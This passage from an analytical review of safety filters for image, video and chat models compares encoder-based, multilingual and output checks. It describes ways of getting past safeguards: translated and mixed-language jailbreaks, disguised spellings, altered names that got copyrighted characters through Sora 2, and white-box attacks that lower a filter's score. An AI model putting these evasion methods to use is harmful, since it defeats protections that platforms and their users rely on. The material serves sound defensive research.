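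Latent Guard, from 2024, was an early filter of this kind. It adds a trained layer to the encoder's output, which places prompts containing a forbidden concept near that concept. It still uses a blocklist, but it compares meanings instead of spellings. GuardT2I, from the same year, uses a language model to turn the encoder's output back into plain text, which a filter can then check. In that text, "elefant" should come out as "elephant". The result resembles Lee and Ng's restored spelling, but it is based on the encoder's output instead of the letters the user typed.

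### Reading the encoder's internal states

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *AEIOU*, argued against looking for unsafe content in the encoder's final output, because by then the encoder has blended everything in the prompt. They compared two prompts about a woman standing on a beach, one of which specified that she was naked. The final outputs were still close together, because the one word that changed the picture completely was only a small part of the sentence.

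Their filter works inside the encoder. Each layer contains several attention heads, which are separate units that pick up different aspects of the text. Some of the heads distinguished violent prompts from harmless ones very clearly, and others did better with sexual or hateful ones. For each head, Wang and colleagues collected its outputs for a set of forbidden prompts and a set of harmless ones and calculated a direction

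*u* = *S*⁻¹(*μ*₁ − *μ*₀)

Here *μ*₁ is the average output for the forbidden prompts, *μ*₀ is the average for the harmless ones, and *S* measures how much prompts of the same kind differ. The direction separates the two groups as far as possible relative to the variation within each.

For a new prompt, the head's output is *c*, and the filter calculates how far *c* extends along *u*:

(*c* · *u*) / |*u*|

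If *u* is (3, 4) and *c* is (2, 1), the result is (6 + 4) / 5, or 2. The filter averages this result over every head in every layer and blocks the prompt if the average is above a threshold. The encoder calculates the heads' outputs anyway, so the check took less than a thousandth of a second per prompt with the smallest encoder tested.

The test used about 35,000 prompts, of which 25,008 were harmless captions from a standard collection of photographs. The others came from users, forum posts and five programs that generate disguised prompts. Wang and colleagues trained the filter on 2,000 random prompts and tested it on the rest. The table shows how much each filter caught when its threshold was set to wrongly block 1% of the harmless captions.

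| Filter | What it examines | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Moderation | the prompt's text | 50% |
| Azure AI Content Safety | the prompt's text | 43% |
| GuardT2I | the encoder's output, turned back into text | 35% |
| Latent Guard | the encoder's output, compared with concepts | 17% |
| AEIOU | the heads inside the encoder | 98% |

Latent Guard and GuardT2I did worse here than the two commercial text filters, so access to the encoder was not enough. The thresholds that Wang and colleagues chose raised the catch rates of Latent Guard and GuardT2I to 50% and 71%, but also caused many more false blocks.

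The 98% is probably too high. Wang and colleagues had removed every caption with a sensitive word from the harmless set, and those were the captions most likely to be blocked by mistake. AEIOU had also been trained on a sample from the same collections used to test it. This overlap matters most for a collection of 4,703 prompts from real users, of which OpenAI's filter caught no more than 6%. Many of those prompts contain nothing explicit, so a general text filter had no basis for blocking them, even though they counted as forbidden in this test. The difference was smaller on the disguised MMA-Diffusion prompts, where OpenAI's filter scored 70%, GuardT2I 84% and AEIOU nearly 100%.

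One result does support the idea behind the filter. Wang and colleagues trained another version only on undisguised prompts, and its overall catch rate was almost the same. Unlike Graham's email filter, it could detect disguises that weren't in its training data, because the encoder had already captured their meaning.

AEIOU can also identify the words that raised the score most. Wang and colleagues took 100 forbidden prompts, 87 of which produced a forbidden picture, and deleted the words AEIOU had identified. Only 5 of the shortened prompts still produced a forbidden picture. A platform could use this to tell a user which word caused a refusal, something AOL's sign-up form never told Doug Blackie.

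### Filters from 2025 and 2026

Later work returned to the encoder's final output with better classifiers, and also examined the image generation process. In *SafeGuider*, Qi, Tang and colleagues (2025) studied the numbers the encoder produces for the marker it places at the end of every prompt, which gathers information from all the words before it. They found that harmless and disguised prompts formed distinct groups in these numbers, and that a small neural network could tell them apart.

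That finding and the one from Wang and colleagues, who found a lot of overlap in the encoder's final output, may both be right. Wang and colleagues relied on a two-dimensional map of an output that has hundreds of dimensions. Groups that overlap on such a map may be easy to separate in the full space, just as two flocks of birds at different heights can cast overlapping shadows.

SafeGuider can also edit a prompt that it flags instead of refusing it. It searches for a small change to the tokens that makes the prompt safe and keeps as much of the rest as possible, then generates an image from the edited prompt. This is better than a refusal for someone who has worded a harmless request carelessly.

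Qi and colleagues divided disguised prompts into those that replace explicit words with milder ones and those that add strange symbols, then tested SafeGuider on types it had not been trained on. At most 5.5% of the prompts with milder words succeeded, and at most 1.1% of those with symbols. The prompts with symbols were also the furthest from ordinary prompts in the encoder's output, so the symbols were evidence of a disguised prompt, just as the spelling "V1agra" was evidence of spam. Euphemisms are harder to catch because harmless prompts use the same words.

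InGuard uses the encoder's output to sort prompts into three grades. It blocks the worst, adjusts the encoder's numbers for the doubtful ones and leaves the rest alone. A second detector then checks the half-finished picture. Across the five generators, the system reached a "safety rate" of 97.9% to 98.8%, and it interfered with harmless requests much less than a conventional pair of filters outside the generator. The name suggests that the safety rate counts all safe results. If so, it is easier to raise than a catch rate, because some risky prompts produce a harmless picture even without a filter. On FLUX.2-klein, one of the five generators, about 70% of the pornographic prompts did.

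*When Guidance Becomes a Guard* (Li, Wu and colleagues, October 2026) moved the check into the generator itself. Most image generators run twice at every step, once with the prompt and once without it, and use the difference to push the picture towards the prompt. The paper's filter, CSTI, takes the same difference from a layer in the middle of the generator, as a measure of what the prompt has done to the picture so far. It summarises the difference at steps 5, 10 and 15 out of 50, and a simple classifier then decides whether to stop.

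Li and colleagues tested it on five generators with six collections of prompts for nudity and two for violence. They set each filter's threshold so that the filter blocked 5% of 300 harmless prompts. The table shows the range of average catch rates across the generators.

| Filter | What it examines | Average catch rate |
|---|---|---|
| NSFW Text Classifier | the prompt's text | 25% |
| GuardT2I | the encoder's output, turned back into text | 40–42% |
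| Latent Guard | the encoder's output, compared with concepts | 40–43% |
| IGD | the noise that the generator predicts | 76–91% |
| CSTI | the prompt's effect on the early picture | 92–96% |

IGD and CSTI, which both work during generation, caught about twice as much as the two filters that use only the encoder's output. But DAG, which also works during generation, averaged only 43% to 60%. The comparison left out AEIOU, SafeGuider and InGuard, so it doesn't rule out checking the encoder as an approach. In all of these papers, the researchers' own filter did best in a test they had designed. The harmless prompts were also fairly easy. On harmless prompts written to resemble forbidden ones, CSTI wrongly blocked 5% on one generator and 8% on another, even after extra training on such prompts.

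### Where the filter and the generator still differ

A filter can miss a prompt that would produce a forbidden picture, such as Rockwell's British spelling, or block one that wouldn't, such as "Julius Caesar". To avoid both errors, it would have to flag exactly the prompts from which the generator would make a forbidden picture, which is very unlikely when the filter and the generator are separate programs.

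A separate text filter uses its own tokenizer and has learned from its own examples. InGuard notes that companies need this filter to be fast, so they often choose a small language model, which understands less than the generator's large encoder. The filter then misses misspellings and obscure names that only the larger model recognises. A large guard model should miss fewer of them. It may also recognise disguises that the generator cannot, but blocking those does little harm, since the user wouldn't have got the picture anyway.

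Rewriting the prompt is another way to reduce the mismatch between the filter and the generator. Microsoft's *Addressing AI and Child Sexual Exploitation and Abuse Risks* describes "prompt transformation" as an additional safeguard for its image generation. If a language model changes "elefant" to "elephant" and both systems receive only the new version, they at least start from the same text. Rewriting could also backfire by repairing a misspelling that the encoder would not have understood, so the filter has to check the rewritten prompt as well as the original.

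Even a filter that uses the generator's own encoder doesn't use the same information as the generator. SafeGuider examines the numbers the encoder produces for the closing marker, while Stable Diffusion uses the numbers for every token. Some generators also have several text encoders, such as Stable Diffusion 3.5, which has three. A filter attached to one of them doesn't receive the output of the other two.

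Wang and colleagues tested this by attacking the 2022 model Stable Diffusion 1.4, first with only a check for sensitive words in front of it and then with AEIOU. In one test, the attacking program could only submit prompts and receive the results. It got forbidden pictures from 46 of 100 requests with the word check and from none with AEIOU. In a test that was harder for the filters, the program had a copy of the encoder and used details of how AEIOU worked. It searched for prompts that kept the forbidden meaning for the generator but lowered the filter's score. This succeeded for 75 requests with the word check and 28 with AEIOU, even though the filter and generator used the same encoder.

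Adding 25 of the successful prompts to AEIOU's training data, with extra weight, reduced the 28 to 6. Lowd and Meek had repaired their email filters in much the same way. Combining the original AEIOU with a version of the generator retrained to forget sexual content reduced the number to zero. An attacker can copy an encoder only if its developer has published it. Stable Diffusion's encoder is public, but those of most commercial services are not.

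The owners of a service may not have full access to the model either. Microsoft ran Bing Image Creator on OpenAI's DALL-E 3, and OpenAI told Bellingcat that Microsoft had added its own safety measures. A company that only sends prompts to someone else's generator and receives pictures can't install a filter like AEIOU or CSTI. The researchers tested all of these filters on generators anyone can download. OpenAI says its own image generator uses a language model to assess the request and a second model to check text and pictures, but it doesn't mention a filter that reads the encoder.

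Some forbidden pictures also come from prompts with nothing forbidden in them. Bellingcat described a scene to Bing without naming any organisation, and the resulting picture recreated an Islamic State execution, including the group's flag. The model was trained on similar pictures and filled in the missing details. Even a filter that correctly interpreted the prompt as written might reasonably have allowed it, so the platform has to check the picture as well.

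CSTI comes closer to that than a text filter does, but it decides only after 15 of the 50 steps, so a blocked request still takes about 30% to 40% as long as a finished picture. CSTI also needs separate training for every generator and every forbidden subject, so a company that replaces its generator has to train the filter again.

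## Translated prompts and multilingual classifiers, 2023–2026

A misspelled prompt usually differs from the original by a letter or two, but a translated prompt may share no words with it. A list of English words misses the translation. A classifier can miss it too, even if the generator interprets it well, because the two are trained on different data. A generator's text encoder learns languages from huge amounts of ordinary text and captions. A classifier also needs examples labelled harmful or harmless, and most of those are in English.

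The shortage is greatest for low-resource languages, which have little text of any kind for training AI systems. The generator may also handle these languages poorly, in which case a translated prompt produces the wrong video or nothing useful. The risk is greatest with languages that the generator handles well but the filter doesn't.

### The 79% result and later chatbots

In the best-known study of translated prompts, Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023) translated unsafe English prompts into low-resource languages and gave them to a chatbot. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) reports that translation raised the rate at which the prompts got past the chatbot's safeguards from under 1% to 79%. A review, *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026), identifies the chatbot as GPT-4 and puts the rate for high-resource languages below 15%.

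That result no longer holds for the leading chatbots. *ROK-FORTRESS* (2026) repeated an older test, MultiJail, on 13 models from 2025 and 2026, with 81,900 pairs of prompts and answers in ten languages. For every leading model from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, the rate of unsafe answers in Bengali, Swahili and Javanese was within one percentage point of the rate in high-resource languages such as English and Chinese.

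Models that anyone can download vary much more. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) reports success rates for translated attacks on several of them. In nine languages, including Albanian, Bengali and Amharic, the rate never exceeded 0.6% for one Qwen model but ranged from 7.8% to 25.8% for Olmo-32B. Olmo's lowest rate was in Amharic, perhaps only because it handles Amharic poorly. The 2026 review cites evidence that models follow instructions less reliably in languages with fewer resources.

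These tests measure whether chatbots refuse harmful requests. A chatbot that can interpret such a request well enough to answer it can often also detect the harm. Video platforms usually check inputs with a separate program, so the leading chatbots' progress doesn't show that these checks have improved.

### Learning from translated examples

Machine translation of English examples is the cheapest way to give a classifier examples in many languages. For *CREST*, Bansal and Mishra (2025) trained a guard model on examples in 13 languages to cover 100. To choose the 13, they translated a set of harmful prompts into all 100 languages and used XLM-R, a multilingual language model, to turn the text into numbers. They averaged the numbers for each language and used a standard clustering method to sort the languages into eight groups. They then trained on one or two widely used languages from each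 group, so that the training would also help with similar languages in that group.

In tests, the models worked well in languages they had not been trained on. A version trained only on Hindi scored 83.9% on Assamese, compared with 84.7% for a version trained on Assamese. The larger of the two finished models averaged 86.3% in English and between 82.6% and 86.3% in eleven low-resource languages it had not been trained on.

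These percentages are F1 scores, the usual measure for guard models. F1 is twice the number of correct blocks, divided by that same figure plus the number of false blocks and misses. The score depends heavily on the share of test prompts that are harmful. A filter that blocks everything scores 95% if 90 of 100 prompts are harmful, but 18% if only 10 are.

The tests outside English were also machine translations, so CREST mostly had to recognise the same kind of text it had learned from. On Cultural Kaleidoscope, a collection of native material, the larger model scored only 57% and the smaller one 69%. Bansal and Mishra acknowledge that translation quality limits what they can conclude from their results.

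In *IndicGuard*, Bramhecha, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) also relied on translation, using Google Translate to produce about 33,000 examples in each of ten South Asian languages for training a guard model. The model's F1 score on prompts was 89.1% in English and averaged 87.9% in the other languages. The test examples again came from the same translation process as the training examples, which may partly explain why the gap is small.

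They also report that IndicGuard blocked none of the harmless prompts in XSTest, a collection of 450 prompts designed to expose false blocks. But they give 58.57% for unsafe prompts caught and 58.67% for overall accuracy, which are exactly the results the model would get if 449 prompts were counted as unsafe and only one as safe. It would have caught 263 of the 449 and passed the single safe prompt, getting 264 of 450 right. The reported zero is therefore almost no evidence about false blocks.

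Developers can check a translation by translating it back. *CultureGuard* (2025), the model that IndicGuard was meant to improve on, kept a translated example only if its English back-translation received the same safety label as the original. *Not Safe for All* (2026), an audit of how image generators' safety systems handle dialects, ran a similar check and found that 98.5% of its prompts kept the same content. The audit cautions that this doesn't replace a native speaker's judgement of whether the wording sounds natural. Back-translation can hide stilted wording, because the sentence may sound natural once it is back in English.

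The strongest evidence against relying on translation comes from Singapore, where people mix English, Chinese, Malay and Tamil in everyday speech. *LIONGUARD 2* (Tan, Chua and colleagues, 2025) describes a filter for the Singapore government, built mostly from about 20,000 comments on local forums. The filter uses an existing OpenAI model to turn text into numbers, so only a small classifier has to be trained, which takes less than two minutes.

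Tan and colleagues added Malay and Tamil translations of the comments. On the three Tamil tests, F1 fell from 51%, 46% and 30% with the local comments alone to 23%, 37% and 23% with the translations. The researchers suspect that the translating model lost the offensive meaning or missed the context. If translation turns an insult into a polite sentence but the label stays "harmful", the classifier learns to treat the polite sentence as harmful.

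LionGuard 2 also handled misspellings well. When Tan and colleagues added misspellings, punctuation and changes of capitals to a test of Singapore English, its F1 score fell from 87.1% to 85.6%, while that of OpenAI's moderation filter fell from 64.0% to 52.2%. But these errors were random, and someone trying to evade the filter would keep the ones that worked. LionGuard 2 did worst in Tamil, where even its better results ranged from 65% to 72%.

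### When the alphabet becomes the danger sign

*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a report on a guard model from the company Astroware AI, describes an early design in which the developers translated only the harmful examples. Nearly every training text in a non-Latin script was therefore harmful, and the classifier learned to treat the script as evidence of harm. It rated the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" as almost certainly unsafe.

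The classifier blocked innocent sentences because of the script they were written in, which is the Scunthorpe problem on the scale of a whole language. A list of exceptions would not fix this, since it would need every harmless sentence in Chinese. SpamBayes had similarly learned to treat Korean text as a sign of spam from an inbox in which all the Korean mail was spam.

In response, the developers wrote a harmless counterpart to each type of harmful request, on the same topic and with many of the same words. For example, they paired a request for help committing arson with a question about investigating it. They then translated both into 46 languages besides English. If each language appears in both the harmful and the harmless examples, the classifier can no longer use a prompt's script to predict whether it is harmful.

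Translation also introduced errors. One translating model refused a request in Swahili, and an English-only check let the refusal into the training data as a harmless example. The developers now compare each translation with 16 typical refusals, using numerical representations of their meaning. Another model repeated so many words in Yoruba that the developers added a check for repetition. They also had a language model verify that harmful requests had kept their meaning, but in an Amharic trial it rejected 29 of 30 translations that other checks, including a manual review, had found accurate. They turned this check off for Amharic, Hausa and Yoruba, even though translations into these languages are the least reliable.

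The table shows the results for the smaller of HaloGuard's two versions.

| Language group | Harmless prompts blocked | Harmful prompts missed |
|---|---|---|
| English | 22.1% | 0.3% |
| European languages and Hebrew | 16.2% | 1.0% |
| Chinese, Japanese and Korean | 22.5% | 1.4% |
| Arabic script | 22.9% | 2.0% |
| Southeast Asian | 62.7% | 8.7% |
| Indic | 68.5% | 5.8% |

The report concludes that the repair was partial and that every group still has far more false blocks than English. That comparison uses an English rate of 4.3%, taken from seven other tests. Compared with the table's English rate of 22.1%, Chinese, Japanese, Korean and Arabic-script prompts do about as well as English. A general bias against non-Latin scripts would not produce that pattern.

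The Indic and Southeast Asian results are bad by either comparison. The larger version still blocked 60.7% of harmless prompts in the Indic group and 52.6% in the Southeast Asian group. Each group's result may reflect only one language, because the table's overall averages match a calculation that counts each of the 17 languages in the public test PolyGuardPrompts once. That test's only Indic language is Hindi, and its only Southeast Asian language is Thai.

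It is still unclear why HaloGuard produced more false blocks in Indic and Southeast Asian languages than in Chinese, Japanese and Korean, which had about a third as many. Its developers blame a shortage of harmful training examples, but by their own figures such examples made up 28.7% of the Indic data and 30.1% of the Southeast Asian data, compared with 25.4% for Chinese, Japanese and Korean.

At these rates, if one prompt in a hundred broke the rule, only about 1.4% of HaloGuard's blocks in the Indic group would be correct. Ordinary prompts would probably cause fewer false blocks than a test full of borderline cases, but a platform could hardly use the filter for Hindi without adjusting it first.

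### Do false blocks and misses have one cause?

HaloGuard's developers trace both the false blocks and the misses to unbalanced training data. Sabadin and colleagues argue instead that both errors occur because filters classify a message by its words and style rather than by what it does. Such a filter blocks harmless people whose speech resembles its examples of abuse. It also misses abuse that contains no flagged words or is in a language, dialect or script its examples didn't cover.

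They illustrate this with a message in which someone asks a 13-year-old not to tell her mother about some chats. The sender could be an unknown adult or an older sister planning a surprise present. The wording is the same in both cases, so a filter that examines only the message must treat them alike.

Their best evidence that more data won't solve the problem comes from a 2019 study of African American English, which found that classifiers were up to twice as likely to label tweets offensive if they were in this dialect. English has more training data than any other language, so a shortage of English text can't be the whole explanation. A shortage of correctly labelled text in the dialect might still explain all of it. In the same study, annotators were less likely to call a tweet offensive once they knew its probable dialect.

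If the two errors share a cause, reducing one can worsen the other. Raising the threshold for a dialect reduces false blocks of its speakers but also lets through more abuse aimed at them. Sabadin and colleagues therefore want developers to publish both error rates for every language. The evidence that both errors affect the same people is limited, as they acknowledge, because most studies of false blocks concern English dialects and most studies of misses concern low-resource languages.

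### Five filters in eleven languages

Sabadin and colleagues tested whether existing filters can separate harmful messages from harmless ones that resemble them. The test cases came from HateCheck and its multilingual version, and native-speaking experts had written or validated them. The harmful cases, about 140 per language, were hateful statements without slurs, swearing or open insults. The harmless cases, about 900 per language, included mentions of minority groups, swearing for emphasis, and replies that quoted hateful remarks to criticise them.

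The filters were a word list, a toxicity classifier, two Qwen3Guard guard models, one small and one larger, and PolyGuard, a multilingual guard model. For each filter and language, Sabadin and colleagues measured the probability that a random hateful case would score higher than a random harmless one, where 50% is chance. The word list doesn't produce scores, so they used the average of its accuracy on hateful cases and its accuracy on harmless ones. They compared the results with the accuracy of individual native speakers on the same cases, averaged the same way.

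In 51 of the 55 filter-language pairs, the filter did reliably worse than the native speakers, by 6 to 55 percentage points. Three of the four exceptions were in French, where the native speakers had called 55% of the harmless cases hateful. The fourth was PolyGuard in Dutch, which scored 85% against the native speakers' 90%.

The table gives both error rates in three of the languages. The Hindi cases were in Latin letters, as people often write Hindi online.

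| Filter | English: false blocks / misses | Arabic: false blocks / misses | Hindi in Latin letters: false blocks / misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word list | 53% / 61% | 4% / 100% | 0% / 100% |
| Toxicity classifier | 52% / 42% | 44% / 52% | 58% / 19% |
| Qwen3Guard, small | 41% / 15% | 43% / 50% | 23% / 72% |
| Qwen3Guard, larger | 26% / 9% | 29% / 63% | 20% / 77% |
| PolyGuard | 61% / 1% | 69% / 16% | 57% / 40% |

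The word list blocked no harmless Hindi prompts because its Hindi entries are in Devanagari, the usual script for Hindi, and can't match anything typed in Latin letters, whether harmful or harmless. Judged by false blocks alone, the list would appear to treat Hindi speakers better than anyone else.

The larger guard models outperformed the small one mainly in languages where the small one was already fairly good. Across nine languages, the average probability of ranking a hateful case above a harmless one rose from 65% for the small Qwen3Guard to 81% for both the larger one and PolyGuard. In Arabic it rose only from 55% to 59%, and in Hindi it stayed at 54%, although PolyGuard's training had covered both languages. PolyGuard also blocked more harmless cases in Arabic than in any other language and missed more hateful ones there than anywhere except Hindi. None of the other four filters showed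 clear signs of both errors being concentrated in the same language.

Some difference between languages would appear by chance. Sabadin and colleagues calculate that if a filter had a true error rate of 10% in each of ten languages, a test with 100 cases per language would show an average gap of 9.2 points between the best and worst. The guard models' miss rates varied between languages by well more than chance would produce, but the false-block rates of the two larger models did not.

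The test used hate speech, which put the three guard models at a disadvantage because their developers had built them to judge requests to a chatbot. None of the eleven languages is low-resource, so the test provides little evidence about languages such as Amharic or Javanese.

Sabadin and colleagues conclude that all five filters classify prompts largely by form. This is true of the word list by design. The other four separated the two kinds of case badly in the test, but a filter that doesn't understand Hindi in Latin letters would also score close to chance. They also predict that a filter built to recognise harmful behaviour, such as isolating someone or demanding money, would do better and vary less between languages. This prediction is the larger part of their argument, but it is untested because the necessary test collections don't yet exist for grooming, coercion or scams.

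All three have an interest in the answer through their roles at Tuteliq, which develops systems to detect harmful behaviour in online conversations. Sabadin is its founder and chief executive, Harding is its co-founder and chief scientific officer, and Kingston is a senior adviser. They declare this interest and tested none of Tuteliq's products.

### Mixed languages and borrowed scripts

Many people switch languages in the middle of a sentence, which gives a filter less text in each language to work with. In *Minionese*, Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (2026) tested chatbot safety in 18 languages with plain translations, stilted translations, mixed-language prompts and prompts in a borrowed script. All four weakened safety, but in different ways. The effect of a borrowed script depended on the script, while mixed-language prompts weakened safety even with the lowest-resource languages.

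Guard models differ greatly on prompts that mix languages. On a test of harmful prompts of this kind, the larger CREST model had an F1 of 92%, and DuoGuard, a model of similar size, had 53%. HaloGuard's developers say they have only partly covered such prompts, since each translated example is in a single language. They also told the translating models always to write Hindi in Devanagari, which makes the training data tidier but leaves out Hindi typed in the Latin alphabet, a very common practice.

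### Chinese prompts and video generators

Direct evidence on translation and video generators is scarce. *SafeGen-Bench* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026) included a small translation test in a study of video models that take a picture as the first frame and a prompt describing what happens next. A harmless picture and a harmless prompt can combine to produce a harmful video. For example, photographs of two rival politicians and a request to make them hug could produce a misleading video.

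Their collection has 392 such pairs in ten categories of harm. The language model GPT-4o scored how unsafe each finished video was, based on frames from it, and another program scored its quality, including how well it followed the prompt. Of five video models, Runway's Gen-3 Turbo had the lowest average unsafety score, 17.1, and CogVideoX the highest, 44.5. Gen-3 Turbo's low score was partly due to poor performance, as it also had the lowest quality score and struggled with a simple request for a person dancing. Filters that checked only the text or only the picture had a failure rate of 80% across seven of the ten categories.

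Ma and colleagues translated the prompts from two categories into Chinese and gave them to the three models that anyone can download.

| Category and model | Unsafety, original → Chinese | Quality, original → Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Self-harm, I2VGen-XL | 37.2 → 28.8 | 51.9 → 46.3 |
| Self-harm, CogVideoX | 70.8 → 32.0 | 70.0 → 60.6 |
| Self-harm, Open-Sora-Plan | 36.4 → 37.7 | 65.6 → 67.5 |
| Misinformation, I2VGen-XL | 9.2 → 1.1 | 35.0 → 24.4 |
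| Misinformation, CogVideoX | 30.6 → 1.3 | 53.8 → 21.3 |
| Misinformation, Open-Sora-Plan | 20.6 → 16.4 | 51.3 → 28.8 |

Both unsafety and quality fell in five of the six rows. Ma and colleagues attribute this to the models' difficulty understanding the altered prompts. The exception was Open-Sora-Plan on self-harm, presumably because its text encoder understood those Chinese prompts well enough.

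Translation also weakened the text filter, which caught 35% of the self-harm prompts before translation and 9% after. It caught none of the misinformation prompts even before translation. To combine the effects on the filter and the generator, we can multiply the share of prompts that pass by the average unsafety of the videos, assuming that blocked prompts would have scored about the same as the others. For self-harm, the result rises from 24 to 34 for Open-Sora-Plan and from 24 to 26 for I2VGen-XL, but falls from 46 to 29 for CogVideoX. Whether translation made a system more or less dangerous therefore depended on how much Chinese the generator understood.

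Each category has only about 40 prompts, and the five models were old by the time the study appeared. All of them date from 2024 or earlier, and Ma and colleagues did not test the two commercial models, Gen-3 Turbo and the first version of Kling, in Chinese. Chinese is also a high-resource language. The study can't show what happens when someone submits a Swahili or Tamil prompt to a current video platform. The other studies in this section did not test their guard models on screening prompts for a video generator.

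Current generators probably understand more languages than CogVideoX did, which would remove the accidental protection that came from misunderstanding the prompt. But if a platform rewrites prompts in English before generation, an English-trained filter can check the new version, provided the rewriting hasn't softened the request.

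## Video platforms: checks before and after generation, 2025–2026

An output check examines the finished video, so the prompt's language and spelling shouldn't matter. OpenAI used checks both before and after generation in its video generator Sora 2, which it released at the end of September 2025. In the weeks after the release, users were still getting videos of characters that OpenAI was trying to block.

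### Sora 2's safeguards

Before generating anything, Sora 2 ran the prompt and any attached picture through classifiers and refused the request if one of them flagged it. The system card says OpenAI also adjusted its blocklists, among other things, after outside testers tried to break the system. OpenAI was therefore still using word lists 29 years after AOL's word list refused Doug Blackie, though it doesn't explain what was on its lists or how the matching worked.

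After generation, the system examined frames from the video, a transcript of the speech and a text description of the scene. OpenAI had trained one of the models that did this, which it calls a reasoning monitor, to apply its content policies to both pictures and text. OpenAI describes this stage as protection against prompts that got around the input check.

The transcript is useful against misspellings. If a user disguises a word in a line of dialogue, the character still has to pronounce it normally for viewers to understand it, and speech recognition software will usually write the normal spelling. The generator and the transcriber together recover the disguised word, as Lee and Ng's program did. The scene description could do the same for pictures if a model writes it from the finished frames, but OpenAI doesn't say whether one does.

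A transcript contains only words, however, so it can't show that a voice imitates a particular actor. In *Creating with Sora safely* (2026), OpenAI says Sora also blocked attempts to generate music in the style of living artists, but acknowledges that perfect protection is difficult for audio.

OpenAI relied on consent for videos of real people. At launch, Sora 2 refused to generate public figures from a text prompt and blocked videos of any other real person, except users who had opted in through a feature called cameo. Unlike a blocklist, this system lists the people it may show and refuses everyone else, so nobody has to anticipate every misspelling of every celebrity's name. But it still has to detect that a face in a video belongs to a real person, which is difficult if the person isn't famous.

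OpenAI later relaxed the rule. By March 2026 users could upload photographs of friends and relatives after declaring that they had permission. OpenAI did not verify the declarations, but it applied stricter filters to those videos. People who had opted in could see and delete every video that featured them, including other users' drafts.

To test the safeguards, OpenAI collected thousands of prompts from its testers and gave them to a version of the model that tries to fulfil every request. It then measured how many of the unsafe results the safeguards blocked. The published results cover sexual content, self-harm, violence, political persuasion and extremism, but there is no official catch rate for requests for copyrighted characters, which soon caused trouble.

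### Altered names and indirect descriptions

Sora 2 at first allowed copyrighted characters unless the owner objected. After users made clips of famous cartoon characters shoplifting and attending a Nazi rally, OpenAI reversed the rule and blocked characters unless the owner agreed. 404 Media's *OpenAI Can’t Fix Sora’s Copyright Infringement Problem* describes a test of the new rule.

Sora refused plain requests for a Nintendo game, a Fox cartoon and a well-known political streamer. For the game and the streamer, the reporter then altered the name and added a little context. For the cartoon, the reporter left out the name and described the characters. Sora accepted all three new prompts. It recreated the game accurately, and the cartoon looked like a clip from the show, with recognisable voices. The streamer's face wasn't exact, but the hair, glasses, voice and background were similar.

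The article reports three successes but doesn't count failed attempts, so it can't be used to calculate a catch rate. It's also unclear how much the altered spelling contributed, because the generator might have identified the subject from context alone. The cartoon is the harder case for a text filter. Its prompt contained no name to normalise, so the filter would have had to recognise the characters from their description, as the generator did.

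It is less clear why the output check let the videos through. The cartoon clip should have been as easy to recognise as one made from a plain prompt. OpenAI may have been checking finished videos for sex and violence but not yet for characters, or it may have checked for characters and missed these. 404 Media did not know how the moderation worked, and OpenAI did not respond to its questions.

404 Media argues that filters can't solve the problem. Sora can produce a character only because it was trained on videos of that character, and as long as the model contains the material, users will find words that get the model to reproduce it. The only real remedy would be to remove the videos from the training data and retrain the model. According to 404 Media, that would be extremely expensive, and Sora probably couldn't work without the material.

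This is a good argument against word lists but a weaker one against output checks. A user who finds words that get past the list still doesn't get the video if a second program recognises the character and blocks it. 404 Media itself calls checking the finished picture more expensive but effective. Removing a character from the training data also wouldn't help when the user supplies a picture of it, which many video generators allow. A model that wasn't trained on a cartoon character can still animate a drawing of it.

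### Removing a concept without retraining

*Video Unlearning via Low-Rank Refusal Vector* (Facchiano, Saravalle and colleagues, 2025) shows how to remove a concept from a video generator without retraining, by editing its weights directly. The method uses only five pairs of inputs. The inputs in each pair differ in a single respect. For example, both might describe the same woman, but only one specifies that she is naked.

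The researchers ran each pair through the generator, recorded the numbers at one of its layers and subtracted the harmless input's numbers from the other's. They called the average of the five differences the refusal vector, *r*. If a new request produces the numbers *x* at that layer, the edit replaces them with

*x* − *λ* (*x* · *r* / |*r*|²) *r*

This subtracts the part of *x* that points in the direction of *r*, and *λ* sets how much of that part to remove. If *r* is (0, 5) and *x* is (2, 3), that part is (0, 3), so with *λ* at 1 the result is (2, 0). A request with no part in the direction of *r* stays the same.

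The next layer multiplies these numbers by a fixed table of weights, *W*, so the developer can build the subtraction into *W* once instead of repeating it for every video. The edited model runs as fast as before and has no separate filter that someone could switch off.

Concepts overlap, however. The direction for pornography, for instance, partly coincides with the directions for "woman" and "man", so removing all of it would damage harmless videos of people. Facchiano and colleagues therefore removed only the parts of the direction that varied strongly between the paired inputs and little among neutral subjects such as dogs and trees.

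Tests of the edit used Open-Sora and ZeroScopeT2V, two generators that anyone can download. GPT-4o classified the videos from their frames, and the share it marked unsafe fell by an average of 36.3% in one set of tests and 58.2% in the other. If 50 of 100 prompts had produced an unsafe video before the edit, about 32 would still do so at the first rate and 21 at the second. The reduction is useful for an edit that needs five examples, but far too small for a platform to drop its filters.

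404 Media overstated the cost of removing material, but the removal would have to be more complete than this method provides. A film studio would also want to protect hundreds of characters. Each would need its own examples and its own direction, and each added direction increases the risk of damaging harmless output. Combining the two approaches may work best, as when Wang and colleagues' AEIOU filter and a retrained image generator together defeated their strongest attack.

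### Checking the picture and the prompt together

*SafeGen-Bench* had shown that a harmless picture and a harmless prompt can together produce a harmful video, which separate checks will miss. In *ConceptGuard*, Ma, Cai and colleagues (2025) built a check that examines the picture and prompt together before generation.

It works in four steps:

1. CLIP turns the picture and the prompt into 768 numbers each.
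2. An attention mechanism adjusts each set of numbers in light of the other, and a small network decides how much weight each should get.
3. The program compares the combined result with 200 forbidden concepts, such as shooting and self-harm.
4. If the highest score is above a threshold, the program subtracts the 15 closest concepts from the prompt's numbers during the early steps of generation. An image editor also removes the closest concept from the picture.

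The user still gets a video, but without the forbidden part. The subtraction is similar to the one Facchiano and colleagues used, but it applies to a single request and doesn't change the model's weights.

As a detector, ConceptGuard was right 97.6% of the time. The hardest inputs paired a forbidden picture with a harmless prompt. On those it scored 94.4%, compared with 77.3% for Latent Guard combined with a simple picture check. A method that compared only the text with the forbidden concepts scored 50%, the same as guessing.

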